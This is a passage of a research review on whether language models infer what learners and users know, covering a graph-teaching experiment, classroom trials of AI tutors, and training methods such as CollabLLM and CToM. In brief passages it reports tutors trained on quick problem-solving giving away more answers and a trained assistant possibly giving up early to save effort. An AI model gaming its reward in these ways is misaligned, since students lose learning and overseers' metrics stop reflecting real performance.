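
The 2026 study tested twelve language models released in 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each run, a model worked through 20 graphs and their mirror images without feedback, and most models did about 30 to 40 runs. Most runs scored near the Bayes-optimal benchmark, matching the better human teachers, and the Bayes-optimal strategy best fitted most models' choices. The exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, for which different runs fitted different strategies,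 as different people did.

Most models also tended to do worse on the graphs that people did worse on. For seven models, the correlation with human scores across the 20 graphs was between about 0.76 and 0.89. For two more it was about 0.46 to 0.56, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick it was not significant. These correlations are weaker evidence of the models' method than the fitted strategies are, because a graph can be hard for more than one reason.

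The contrast between divided people and uniform models is also less striking than it looks, because the human participants were different individuals, whereas each model's runs all came from the same network, with the graphs in a different order. For eight of the twelve models, the researchers also set the temperature to zero, which reduces random variation in the answers.

Harootonian and colleagues suggest that effort may explain part of the difference. Working out what someone else knows is tiring, so people often settle for a rule that is good enough, but effort may not constrain a model in the same way. Researchers could test this explanation by making models answer quickly or with few words of reasoning. If it is right, the models should shift towards simpler rules.

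### Prompts to think about the learner's gaps

A second experiment tested ways to change how the models taught. Each run had 15 practice trials, followed by five test graphs on which the reward heuristic leads to bad advice. During practice, the models in some runs had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know before teaching. In other runs, they had to mark three connections to the most valuable circles, and in the rest they simply taught.

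In the earlier study, marking the learner's likely gaps improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted after they stopped marking them. Marking valuable circles pushed people towards the heuristic. People who taught without marking anything did worse on the test if they had practised on graphs where the heuristic worked.

The models marked well, mostly picking connections that the learner was unlikely to know, but their teaching did not reliably improve. Several taught worse, especially after marking valuable circles. Some of these did worse even during practice, when they taught immediately after marking.

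This differs from SimpleToM, where reminders of what a character knew often helped. One likely reason is that most models already taught almost as well as possible in the graph task, so the prompt could improve little. Harootonian and colleagues also suggest that the models may have treated the marking as a separate task instead of using it to make the decision that followed.

The prompts may have contributed. As printed in the paper's appendix, each set of extra instructions includes a worked example in which a learner moves from circle 4 to circle 6, although the graph in that example doesn't connect them. In the example about valuable circles, one of the three "best" connections joins circles worth a total of two points, although other connections join circles worth five. It is unclear how much these errors mattered, because the models taught well with the ordinary instructions, which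 contain a similar error.

### Does a good fit mean that the model pictures a learner?

A model could make Bayes-optimal choices without estimating what the learner knows. Harootonian and colleagues point out that it might instead have learned a sophisticated mapping from routes and points to good lessons. Shafto and colleagues similarly concede that their equations describe the outcome of teacher and learner reasoning about each other, and that people might reach the same outcome through a simpler psychological process. Strauss also warns that it may be impossible to infer what underlies teaching from what teachers visibly do.

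The researchers propose more demanding tests, with families of graphs designed to defeat shortcuts and with learners that choose routes in unfamiliar ways. A teacher that infers knowledge from behaviour should be able to adapt if it learns, for example, that a learner always avoids the left-hand side, while a teacher using a memorised mapping would keep giving the old advice.

Researchers can also look inside the teacher. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 participants as they chose examples for learners, and linked the learners' beliefs to activity in regions associated with mentalizing. Researchers can go further with a language model, because they can alter its internal signals. In their study of false-belief stories, Sahin and colleagues found a general mechanism for detecting out-of-date records.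 They also removed the signal that Qwen2.5-14B uses to distinguish false beliefs from true ones, and the components that retrieve the answer then attended more to where the object was now than to where the character had last seen it. In a similar experiment on the graph task, researchers could look for a signal that the learner doesn't know S→B, remove it, and check whether the model chooses a different lesson.

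Inferring what the learner knows is easy here because the learner is perfectly rational. It never overlooks a better route that it knows, so going to A proves that it didn't know about S→B. If the learner instead missed known better routes some fraction of the time, S→B would remain the best lesson in the small graph as long as that fraction was below one half. Above that, the learner's route would be such weak evidence of what it knows that S→C and C→D would become better choices. The method therefore still works when the learner is somewhat careless, but the teacher needs to know roughly how careless.

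A more serious limitation is that the learner lacks some connections but never believes in one that doesn't exist. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms has a false rule, and a teacher may need to dislodge it as well as supply the right one. Strauss's definition of teaching covers false beliefs and misunderstandings as well as missing knowledge, but the graph task tests only missing knowledge. The teacher in this task also cannot ask questions or see whether the lesson worked.

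In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teaching as a conversation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to tutor an even smaller one in mathematics, and rewarded it according to how much the student's chance of solving the problem improved. Each student had a hidden preference, such as wanting to know why a step is valid or wanting the solution broken into subgoals. A filter blocked any instruction that didn't match the preference, so the same explanation could not work for every student.

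The students solved 36% of the problems unaided, 48.6% with the untrained tutor and 69.0% with the trained one. With a tutor trained only on students without preferences, they solved 52.0%, so most of the gain came from practice with varied students. The improvement also extended to three preferences absent from training.

This is evidence that a model can learn to adapt to individual students, but the task required only simple inference. When the filter blocked an instruction, the student replied with the reason, for example by asking for a step-by-step plan, and the tutor could succeed by following that request. On a separate benchmark, training raised the tutor's overall pedagogy score from 52.5% to 79.2%, but its score for locating the mistake in a student's work fell from 37.1% to 30.3%.

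Language models may use even less of this ability when given ordinary tutoring prompts. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Borchers and Shou removed important information about the learner from language models' prompts, and the models' tutoring replies hardly changed. In the graph task, however, the learner's route was one of only three things the model saw on each trial, and the instructions explained how to interpret it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring, proposes judging a tutor's estimate of the learner by whether it changes what the tutor does. A model that passes this test in the graph task can still fail it with real students.

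## AI tutors with real students

The learner in the graph task never guessed, lost interest or asked for the answer. Real students do all three, so a tutor that reasons well about a simulated learner may still teach a class no better than a textbook. Researchers have now tested AI tutors on thousands of students. The students learned more in several of the trials, but it is usually unclear whether the tutor's inferences about them contributed.

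### The tutoring loop

A tutor that adapts to a student collects evidence, such as a wrong answer, and uses it to estimate the learner state, meaning what the student knows and misunderstands. It then chooses a teaching action, the student's response provides new evidence, and the cycle repeats. In the fractions example, the evidence was the answer 2/7, the estimate was that the pupil probably had the misconception, and the action was giving the counterexample.

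Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994, is the classic way for software to keep such an estimate up to date. For each skill, the software stores a probability P that the student has learned it. Three other numbers describe the skill: the chance g that a student who hasn't learned it guesses right, the chance s that a student who has learned it slips, and the chance t of learning it while working on one problem. After each answer, the software applies Bayes' rule and then allows for learning:

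P(learned | right) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

P(learned | wrong) = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

new P = P(learned | answer) + [1 − P(learned | answer)] × t

With the invented values P = 0.4, g = 0.2, s = 0.1 and t = 0.1, a right answer raises P to 0.78 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.17.

P measures whether a student can add fractions but not which mistake the student is making. Asthana and Collins Thompson (2024), in *Towards Educational Theory of Mind for Generative AI*, treat finding the gap behind a mistake as a kind of theory of mind, and trace research on it back to the game BUGGY, in which a computer simulated a pupil with one faulty rule of arithmetic. A teacher had to discover the rule by setting test problems. The designers had to work out the steps of each procedure by hand. Language models could remove most of that work because they can respond to mistakes that nobody listed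 in advance.

### What 88 studies measured

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (October 2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutors to see how much of the loop the studies covered.

| What the study did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Made an explicit estimate of the learner's state | 20 |
| Used the estimate to choose a teaching action | 14 |
| Followed the whole path from estimate and action to an outcome for the learner or the task | 9 |
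| Measured learning in people | 10 |
| Measured transfer to new material or retention after a delay | 1 |

Few studies both model the learner and measure learning. Of the ten studies that measured learning in people, only *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also estimated the learner's state. The other nine can show that a tutor works, but not what a learner model adds. They also don't show that tutors can do without one, because Adak and colleagues counted only explicit estimates, and a chatbot that reads a pupil's wrong answer may infer the misconception without writing it down.

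A model given information about a learner may not use it, as Borchers and Shou's 2025 experiment showed. According to Adak and colleagues, the models in that experiment responded weakly to the student's errors and to the skills a problem required, even where the teaching should have changed. They also cite a study of Spanish tutoring in which models told to keep to a learner's level drifted away from it as the conversation went on.

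Fourteen of the 88 studies used simulated students, which are cheap but can make a tutor look better than it is. A language model playing a confused pupil may be able to answer correctly from the start, or may recover from its confusion faster than a child would. For example, *OnlineMate* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI study companions that list hypotheses about what a student believes, wants and feels before replying. The companions did well, but they were tested on students played by language models.

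### When the AI does the work

Practice scores can also mislead with real students. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned high-school students to practise mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a GPT-4 tutor restricted to guiding them, or with no AI. According to the website Live in the Future, practice scores were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 and 127% higher with the restricted tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised with no AI.

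The restricted tutor prevented that loss, but its users learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes, as Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) point out in *Turning Errors into Successes*. The tutor's users scored 127% higher than those classmates in practice but no higher in the exam. The practice scores reflected what student and chatbot could do together, and students who asked for answers skipped the effort that would have taught them. It is less clear why the restricted tutor didn't help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers.

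Other research suggests that how students use AI matters. A 2026 Stanford review of AI in schools by Fesler and colleagues found that the number of studies is growing rapidly, but far fewer rigorously test cause and effect. As Oreopoulos and colleagues summarise it, AI often improves students' performance while they have it, but the evidence on what they can later do alone is limited and mixed. Tools that guide students' reasoning and discourage copying look more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

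Language models are trained to be helpful, and giving the answer is the most direct way to help, so it takes some effort to make them hold back. Training a tutor on students' success can make this harder. In simulations by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, described by Adak and colleagues, tutors rewarded for getting problems solved quickly gave away more solutions. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) therefore used two measures to train Llama 3.1 8B. The first was another model's prediction of whether the student would reply correctly, which a tutor could raise by stating the answer. The second was GPT-4o's rating of the teaching quality, which can penalise that shortcut.

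Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that many middle-school students using Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online learning platform Khan Academy, sent off-topic messages or tried to get answers that the tutor withholds.

### Conversation compared with lessons and hints

One of the largest gains comes from a Harvard physics course. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had undergraduates take one lesson with an AI tutor built for the course and another in a well-designed active-learning class, in random order. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson on a test immediately afterwards. Live in the Future puts the advantage among the 194 students at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations (SD), with 49 minutes of work instead of 60. For scale, a gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

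The AI lesson differed from the class in many ways, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Adak and colleagues found no explicit estimate of the learner's state in this study, so a large gain is possible without such an estimate, at least on an immediate test.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi (2025) report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message drafted by LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fine-tuned for teaching.

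| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on the next unit is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. Its lead of 10 points over the hints is much more certain.

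Better diagnosis probably doesn't explain that lead. The questions were multiple choice, and the platform had already linked each wrong option to a misconception. It passed this information to LearnLM, and the hints also addressed the misconception behind the pupil's choice. Pupils then had a conversation if they were working with LearnLM, whereas those given a hint had a message to read. One tutor said that her main goal used to be identifying the misconception herself, and that LearnLM's drafts led her to ask pupils what had made them think that was the answer.

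Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests replies to human tutors, seems to have worked similarly. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* report that in a trial with 1,000 elementary-school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Those tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, according to Oreopoulos and colleagues.

### Choosing the next problem

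Chung and colleagues used a model of the learner only to decide how hard the next problem should be. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025, all students had the same lectures and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

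Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed here. Beginners' programs rarely work the first time, often because of a typing error, so it would have counted nearly every first attempt as wrong. With the invented values above, four wrong answers in a row lower P from 0.4 to 0.11, and further wrong answers leave it there, however much the student understands.

The algorithm described each student by three numbers: how well they performed at the start, how well they could perform after all the practice, and how fast they improved. A language model examined the student's attempts and chats to judge how many attempts were serious and whether the student was looking for explanations or answers. The algorithm kept a range of estimates that fitted this evidence, simulated how a student matching each estimate would do on different sequences of problems, and assigned the first problem of the best sequence.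 It then revised its estimates and repeated the process.

Students took the final exam on paper, without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher. Students new to Python gained 0.215 SD, while those with experience gained almost nothing.

The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with adaptive problems spent more time and made more attempts. These differences statistically account for nearly all of the gain. This suggests that problems of the right difficulty helped mainly by keeping students working, though the evidence is weaker than the exam result because the researchers did not randomly assign students to work longer.

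This trial provides the best evidence that modelling the learner increases learning, but the students with adaptive problems also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, though their evidence comes from a pilot analysis of only 28 students. The trial also didn't test a simple adaptive rule, such as moving students up a level after a quick success, which might have worked as well as the detailed estimate.

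### Explaining a mistake or working through it

A tutor can also use a diagnosis to decide what to explain. Asher and colleagues tested this on 400 American adults who could not yet write an equation for a fence of fixed length. Everyone tried three practice problems and got one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation only
- the correct equation with a standard explanation and a diagram
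- the same, plus two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash on the person's own mistake
- a chat in which Gemini 3.5 Flash held back the equation and asked guiding questions, revealing it only after six unsuccessful replies

The sentences about people's own mistakes made no detectable difference to their test scores. People who had the chat worked out the right equation after 64% of their mistakes. On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than people who read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, and the result is only just statistically significant. The chat group did no better on a kind of fence nobody had practised or on a problem combining several features. Their session took 13 minutes instead of about 7.

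The conversation also depended on diagnosing each participant's mistake. One participant thought that a 10-foot gate in a fence removed a whole side of the yard. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just a 10-foot section, a question that would have been pointless for someone who had made a different mistake. Telling people what they had got wrong added little, but questions that made them correct it themselves seem to have helped. Some of that benefit may have come from the extra time the conversation took. To find out how much came from fitting the questions to the person, researchers would need another group that spent as long answering a fixed list of questions.

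The experiment also shows why ratings are a poor objective for a tutor. People who got explanations or the chat rated their feedback clearly more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation rated theirs, but taken together they did not score reliably higher. A tutor trained on such ratings would learn to explain more, whether or not that helped people learn.

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor in ordinary lessons with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. The pupils used a maths practice platform for one class period. Some had an AI tutor that walked them through the solution after a mistake, while others had only worked solutions and videos. The researchers also randomly required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

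Among pupils who had to follow that rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly straight after a mistake. The tutor also added nearly three minutes to the time before their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor correctly answered a question on the first topic they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching topic that they hadn't practised.

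Of the 88 studies, only this one measured transfer or delayed retention. Its results also suggest caution about measuring mastery by streaks. The three-in-a-row rule made pupils 28.7 percentage points more likely to achieve a streak, but on its own it did not clearly improve their scores a week later. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints" that AI had some positive value over no AI.

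### Tutors that wait for a question

In these last two experiments, the tutor stepped in after a wrong answer, whereas pupils using Khanmigo mostly had to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose which year groups would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other year groups had their usual remedial teaching, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

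Pupils assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per school year. This is roughly the gain expected, based on earlier studies, from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI, and far below the roughly 0.3 SD typical of human tutoring. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

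In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a larger figure from the trial, a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. The figure corrects for pupils who left the remedial programme, but it measures the effect of practice and AI together, so it doesn't show that Khanmigo caused the gain.

Low use was also a problem in a study of an AI reading tutor. Pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that the researchers had randomly assigned some children to work alone and others to work with a trained helper. Oreopoulos and Low cite a literacy trial, apparently the same one, in which human encouragement raised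 use but not achievement.

Making the tutor more visible may not be enough to get pupils to write to it more often. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A tutor that waits for questions gets little evidence about a pupil's confusion, so even interpreting that evidence very well would not help much.

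### The sceptical case

Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture that promotes understanding of human cognition and AI, argues in Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024) that chatbots lack what makes teaching possible, a rough idea of what each pupil is thinking. Teachers need this to work out which misconception a pupil has or what knowledge the pupil is drawing on. In his view, a chatbot predicts the next word and has no such idea. In his example, a pen and a crayon together cost $2.50, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. Riley simplified the equation correctly, but the chatbot Khanmigo kept giving hints that he had made a mistake, even after he justified his work further. He also wrote that there was no rigorous evidence that such tools improved learning at scale.

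Later trials have made that last claim out of date. Mathematical errors have also become less of a problem, at least when the tutor is given the solution. A review of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages found five factual errors.

Whether chatbots understand pupils is harder to judge. LearnLM received the misconception from the platform, so its results are weak evidence that it could have found the misconception itself. The edits made by the human tutors supervising it are more informative. The tutors sent about three quarters of its messages unedited. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or was getting frustrated, and another 19.5% changed the tone. So the tutors mostly supplied a sense of the pupil's patience and mood, which supports part of Riley's argument.

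In the fence experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash had no human supervisor. It was given the correct equation and a standard explanation, but had to infer each person's misunderstanding from their replies. Its 64% success rate suggests that a recent model can often understand mistakes well enough to help people correct them, at least in short algebra problems. This may be more difficult in history or literature, where mistakes are harder to define.

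Riley also assumes that teaching works because teachers understand their pupils. These trials provide little direct evidence on this. The gains in Taipei seem to have come mostly from longer effort, and the LearnLM trial found an advantage for conversation when the hints addressed the same misconceptions. A direct test would keep the model, the style of questioning and the lesson time the same, and give the tutor either the pupil's own record or a classmate's. If pupils learned as much from a tutor with a classmate's record, the gains would be due to the questions and the practice. Ruan and colleagues made a similar swap with descriptions of users, and the models' solutions got worse.

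## Training assistants to model the people they work with

Language models have to guess what people want when they help them draft documents, fix code or talk through a bad week. Developers can improve a model's theory of mind in general and hope that this carries over to its work with users, or they can train it on that work directly. One experiment with the general approach found little benefit, while another with the direct approach found more, though only with simulated users.

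### From stories to conversations

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods designed to raise scores on story-based tests and tried them in conversation:

- A "foresee and reflect" prompt tells the model to work out what the user needs but hasn't said, and to anticipate follow-up questions.
- A perspective-taking prompt tells it to infer what the user knows and is missing, and to fit the answer to that.
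- Supervised fine-tuning trains it on false-belief stories together with the right answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards it for answering such stories correctly.

The researchers applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. They also rewrote the training stories so that one character was "I". Most gains on stories were small. On one set, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to at most 52%. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's score on another set from 60.5% to 80.6%.

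In maths, coding and editing, none of the methods helped reliably. On ChatBench, which turns exam questions into conversations, GPT-4o's accuracy rose or fell by less than one percentage point from 83.2%, and Llama's fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points from 71.4%. The only statistically significant change in any subject was in physics, where Llama lost 6.6 points after fine-tuning on stories.

The methods may have failed to help on exam questions partly because these questions contain nearly everything needed to answer them, leaving little to infer about the user. When Ruan and colleagues built a mistaken belief into every request, a prompt to infer the user's beliefs did help. But the methods also failed to help on coding and editing requests that were written with requirements missing, so having little to infer can't be the whole explanation.

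Results were better in counselling. Either prompt raised GPT-4o's average score on one set of conversations by 0.21 points, from 7.37 to 7.58 out of 10. Llama gained at most 0.12 points, and after reinforcement learning its score for ethics and professional boundaries fell by 0.35 points on one set of conversations and 0.40 on the other.

Gong and colleagues do not name the judge that gave these scores. They follow the metrics of *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 rated replies on seven measures, including listening, empathy and safety. The judge was therefore probably a language model, and the gain of 0.21 would mean that it rated the replies slightly higher.

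Gong and colleagues tested whether people would notice the changes by asking 100 participants to discuss a problem such as poor sleep or a breakup. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its altered versions, and the conversation continued from their favourite. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. The Llama version trained with reinforcement learning came first in 11.3% of rankings, below the 20% expected by chance.

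A W near zero can mean that people saw no difference between the replies, or that they disagreed about which was better. Participants' comments suggest that disagreement partly explains the result, since some wanted sympathy before advice and others wanted a short to-do list. The study also compared single replies, and every round continued from the winning reply, so no version had its own conversation in which to build up an understanding of the person.

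### Learning when to ask

Some participants complained that the models "just jump into solutions" without asking about their situation. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, encourages this because people typically rate one reply at a time, and a clarifying question looks less helpful than a full answer.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each reply by the conversation it led to:

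value of a reply = average over simulated futures of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user over the next few turns. The researchers scored the resulting conversations, with a language model judging how interactive they were, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer replies whose conversations had high average scores.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained Llama wrote one immediately and, unprompted, made it convert everything to lower case and drop common words. The simulated user objected, but the final version still failed. CollabLLM first asked how the user wanted to split the text and handle errors, and its function passed every test. A judge that saw only the first replies preferred the immediate code.

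The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a separate set of questions about short texts. It did so for 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o and 16.3% for the untrained Llama. But it also asked for clarification on about 28% of clear questions, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 online workers, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with Llama without CollabLLM's training, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Workers took longest with the third assistant, which was Llama prompted to ask questions. One complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

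This is some of the best evidence that training for longer conversations helps real users. However, the participants rated their own documents, and every conversation had to last at least eight turns, which favors a model trained for long conversations. The experiment also doesn't show that the model forms a picture of the user, since the model may instead have learned which kinds of request usually need a question.

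### Predicting the user's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to make an explicit prediction about the user. In their method, CToM, the assistant writes a short plan at each turn, then asks a question, drafts an answer, or commits, which means submitting the last draft the user saw.

When the assistant chooses to draft, it predicts how the user would reply before showing them the draft, writing the prediction in the user's own voice. Fixed rules then label the predicted reply satisfied or unsatisfied, treating question marks and words such as "wrong", "still" and "instead" as signs of dissatisfaction. If the label is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. It then shows the user the latest version.

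In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a piece of writing with a section on Ultron, the Marvel villain. An ordinary model sends a long draft immediately, and the user reads three drafts and writes two corrections. The CToM assistant first asks about the tone, then writes a hidden draft and predicts that the user will find the Ultron section weak. It rewrites the draft before showing the user anything, and the user accepts the first version they see.

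The predictions help only if they resemble what users actually say, so training compares them with real replies, "real" here meaning those of the simulated user. For the draft that the user saw, the target is the reply the user gave. For the hidden drafts, the researchers asked the simulated user after the conversation how it would have replied. The training then reduces this quantity:

prediction loss = − average of [log P(user's reply | conversation and drafts so far) / length of reply]

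P is the probability the model gives to the reply, and the average is over all drafts. A reply's loss is 2.3 if the model gives every word a probability of 0.1, and 0.69 if it gives every word a probability of 0.5.

A reward for the whole conversation trains the rest of the behaviour:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

The task score and the effort score both range from 0 to 1. In maths, the task score is 1 for a correct answer. In coding, it is the share of tests that the program passes, and in writing, it measures the overlap with a reference article that the assistant never sees. Half of the effort score depends on the number of turns, 40% on the length of the assistant's visible messages, and 10% on the length of the user's messages.

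To turn rewards into training, Zeng and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The assistant attempts the same task several times, here four, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one. Suppose that four coding conversations on the same task earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.163. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. Because each attempt is compared with the others, no human has to decide what a good reward for the task would be.

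The division also amplifies the effort penalty, which has a weight of only 0.01. If all four attempts at a maths problem succeed, their rewards differ only in effort and might be 0.994, 0.996, 0.996 and 0.998. The advantages are again −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22, so the assistant learns to save effort as strongly as it learns to solve the task when only some attempts succeed.

GRPO and prediction training run at the same time. Prediction training gets a signal from every word of a reply, while GRPO gets only one reward per conversation, so a cap limits prediction's influence on the model to at most half of GRPO's.

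### What prediction added

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and the larger Qwen3-32B played the user. The table gives task scores out of 100.

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO, simple prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| CToM's loop and reward, without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

In maths, CToM scored 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary GRPO. Prediction training accounts for only 1.8 points of that 5.5-point difference, because the same loop and reward scored 77.8% without it. It added 4.1 points in coding and 1.1 in writing. The gains in maths and coding are small relative to the margins of error, but prediction training also raised scores in all three subjects when the researchers removed the effort penalty.

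The maths figure also reflects help that an ordinary exam would not give. The assistant had up to four visible attempts, and the simulated user knew the right answer and objected to wrong ones, sometimes naming the faulty step.

Prediction training reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, compared with the same system without it, but made a negligible difference in maths. The model trained with ordinary GRPO required little from the user because it submitted its first program or document without using any feedback, so a comparison with it would be misleading.

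The predictions came to share more words with the user's actual replies. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap rose from 14 to 44 in coding and from 11 to 36 in writing, but only from 12 to 20 in maths. Without prediction training, the final scores were between 13 and 16. The predictions also improved clearly when GPT-4o-mini scored them on meaning instead of wording. Part of the improvement may reflect how predictable the simulated user was, since in coding it was told to reply "ok" when a program seemed right.

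Zeng and colleagues also tried to make the assistant ask more questions, by adding a bonus for varying its choice of action. Scores fell in every subject:

| | Share of actions that were questions | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0% → 22.1% | 79.6 → 72.6 |
| Coding | 2.9% → 20.6% | 51.1 → 48.9 |
| Writing | 32.7% → 46.1% | 19.1 → 18.8 |

More questions did not mean better collaboration, which supports the complaint about the assistant that kept repeating itself. But the result doesn't show that good questions are useless, because the bonus rewarded variety whether or not a question was worth asking, and a maths problem has no missing requirements to ask about. The bonus also raised the share of commits in maths from 2.4% to 9.6%. A maths conversation ended automatically once the assistant gave the right answer, so committing always meant giving up without the right answer. Some of the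 fall in maths may come from the assistant giving up early.

### Why direct training may work better

The most plausible reason the results differ is feedback. With a perspective-taking prompt, a model guesses what the user knows but doesn't find out whether the guess was right. Training on stories corrects wrong answers, but those answers are about where fictional characters will look for things. CToM's training checks each guess against the user's reply.

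CToM also requires a revision when a complaint is predicted, whereas the prompts that Gong and colleagues used leave the model to decide what to do with its guess. Earlier results on SimpleToM suggest that models often fail to apply what they can infer about someone.

Another difference is that Zeng and colleagues trained their model on the kinds of task they tested, while Gong and colleagues trained theirs on stories or not at all. Ordinary GRPO, without predictions, raised the coding score by 15 points, far more than prediction training added. Much of CToM's success therefore did not come from modelling users.

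Nobody has compared the approaches under equal conditions. The two experiments used different base models, maths questions and measures of writing quality, and Zeng and colleagues did not test counselling. They used CollabLLM's coding and writing tasks but did not compare CToM with a model trained by CollabLLM's method. All the trained models were small, apart from GPT-4o. A larger model may already anticipate most complaints, or may benefit more from learning to predict them.

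It is also debatable whether CToM learns to model people. In maths, the simulated user objects when the answer is wrong, so predicting an objection means checking the answer. A model could improve at this by getting better at finding its own errors, without modelling the user. Writing is a better test because the user has private notes about what the document should contain. A more direct test would be to train the assistant with users who have conflicting tastes, show it the same draft after conversations with two of them, and check whether it predicts different replies.

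### What simulated users leave out

Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step. The training would also have to change to work with real users. It can check how a simulated user would have replied to discarded drafts, but a real user would have to read every one of those drafts, which is the work the method is meant to save.

Simulated users are easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

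*UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who supplies a phone number before the assistant asks for it, so the task no longer tests whether the assistant can identify what to ask. Training with such users would do little to teach a model to ask clarifying questions.

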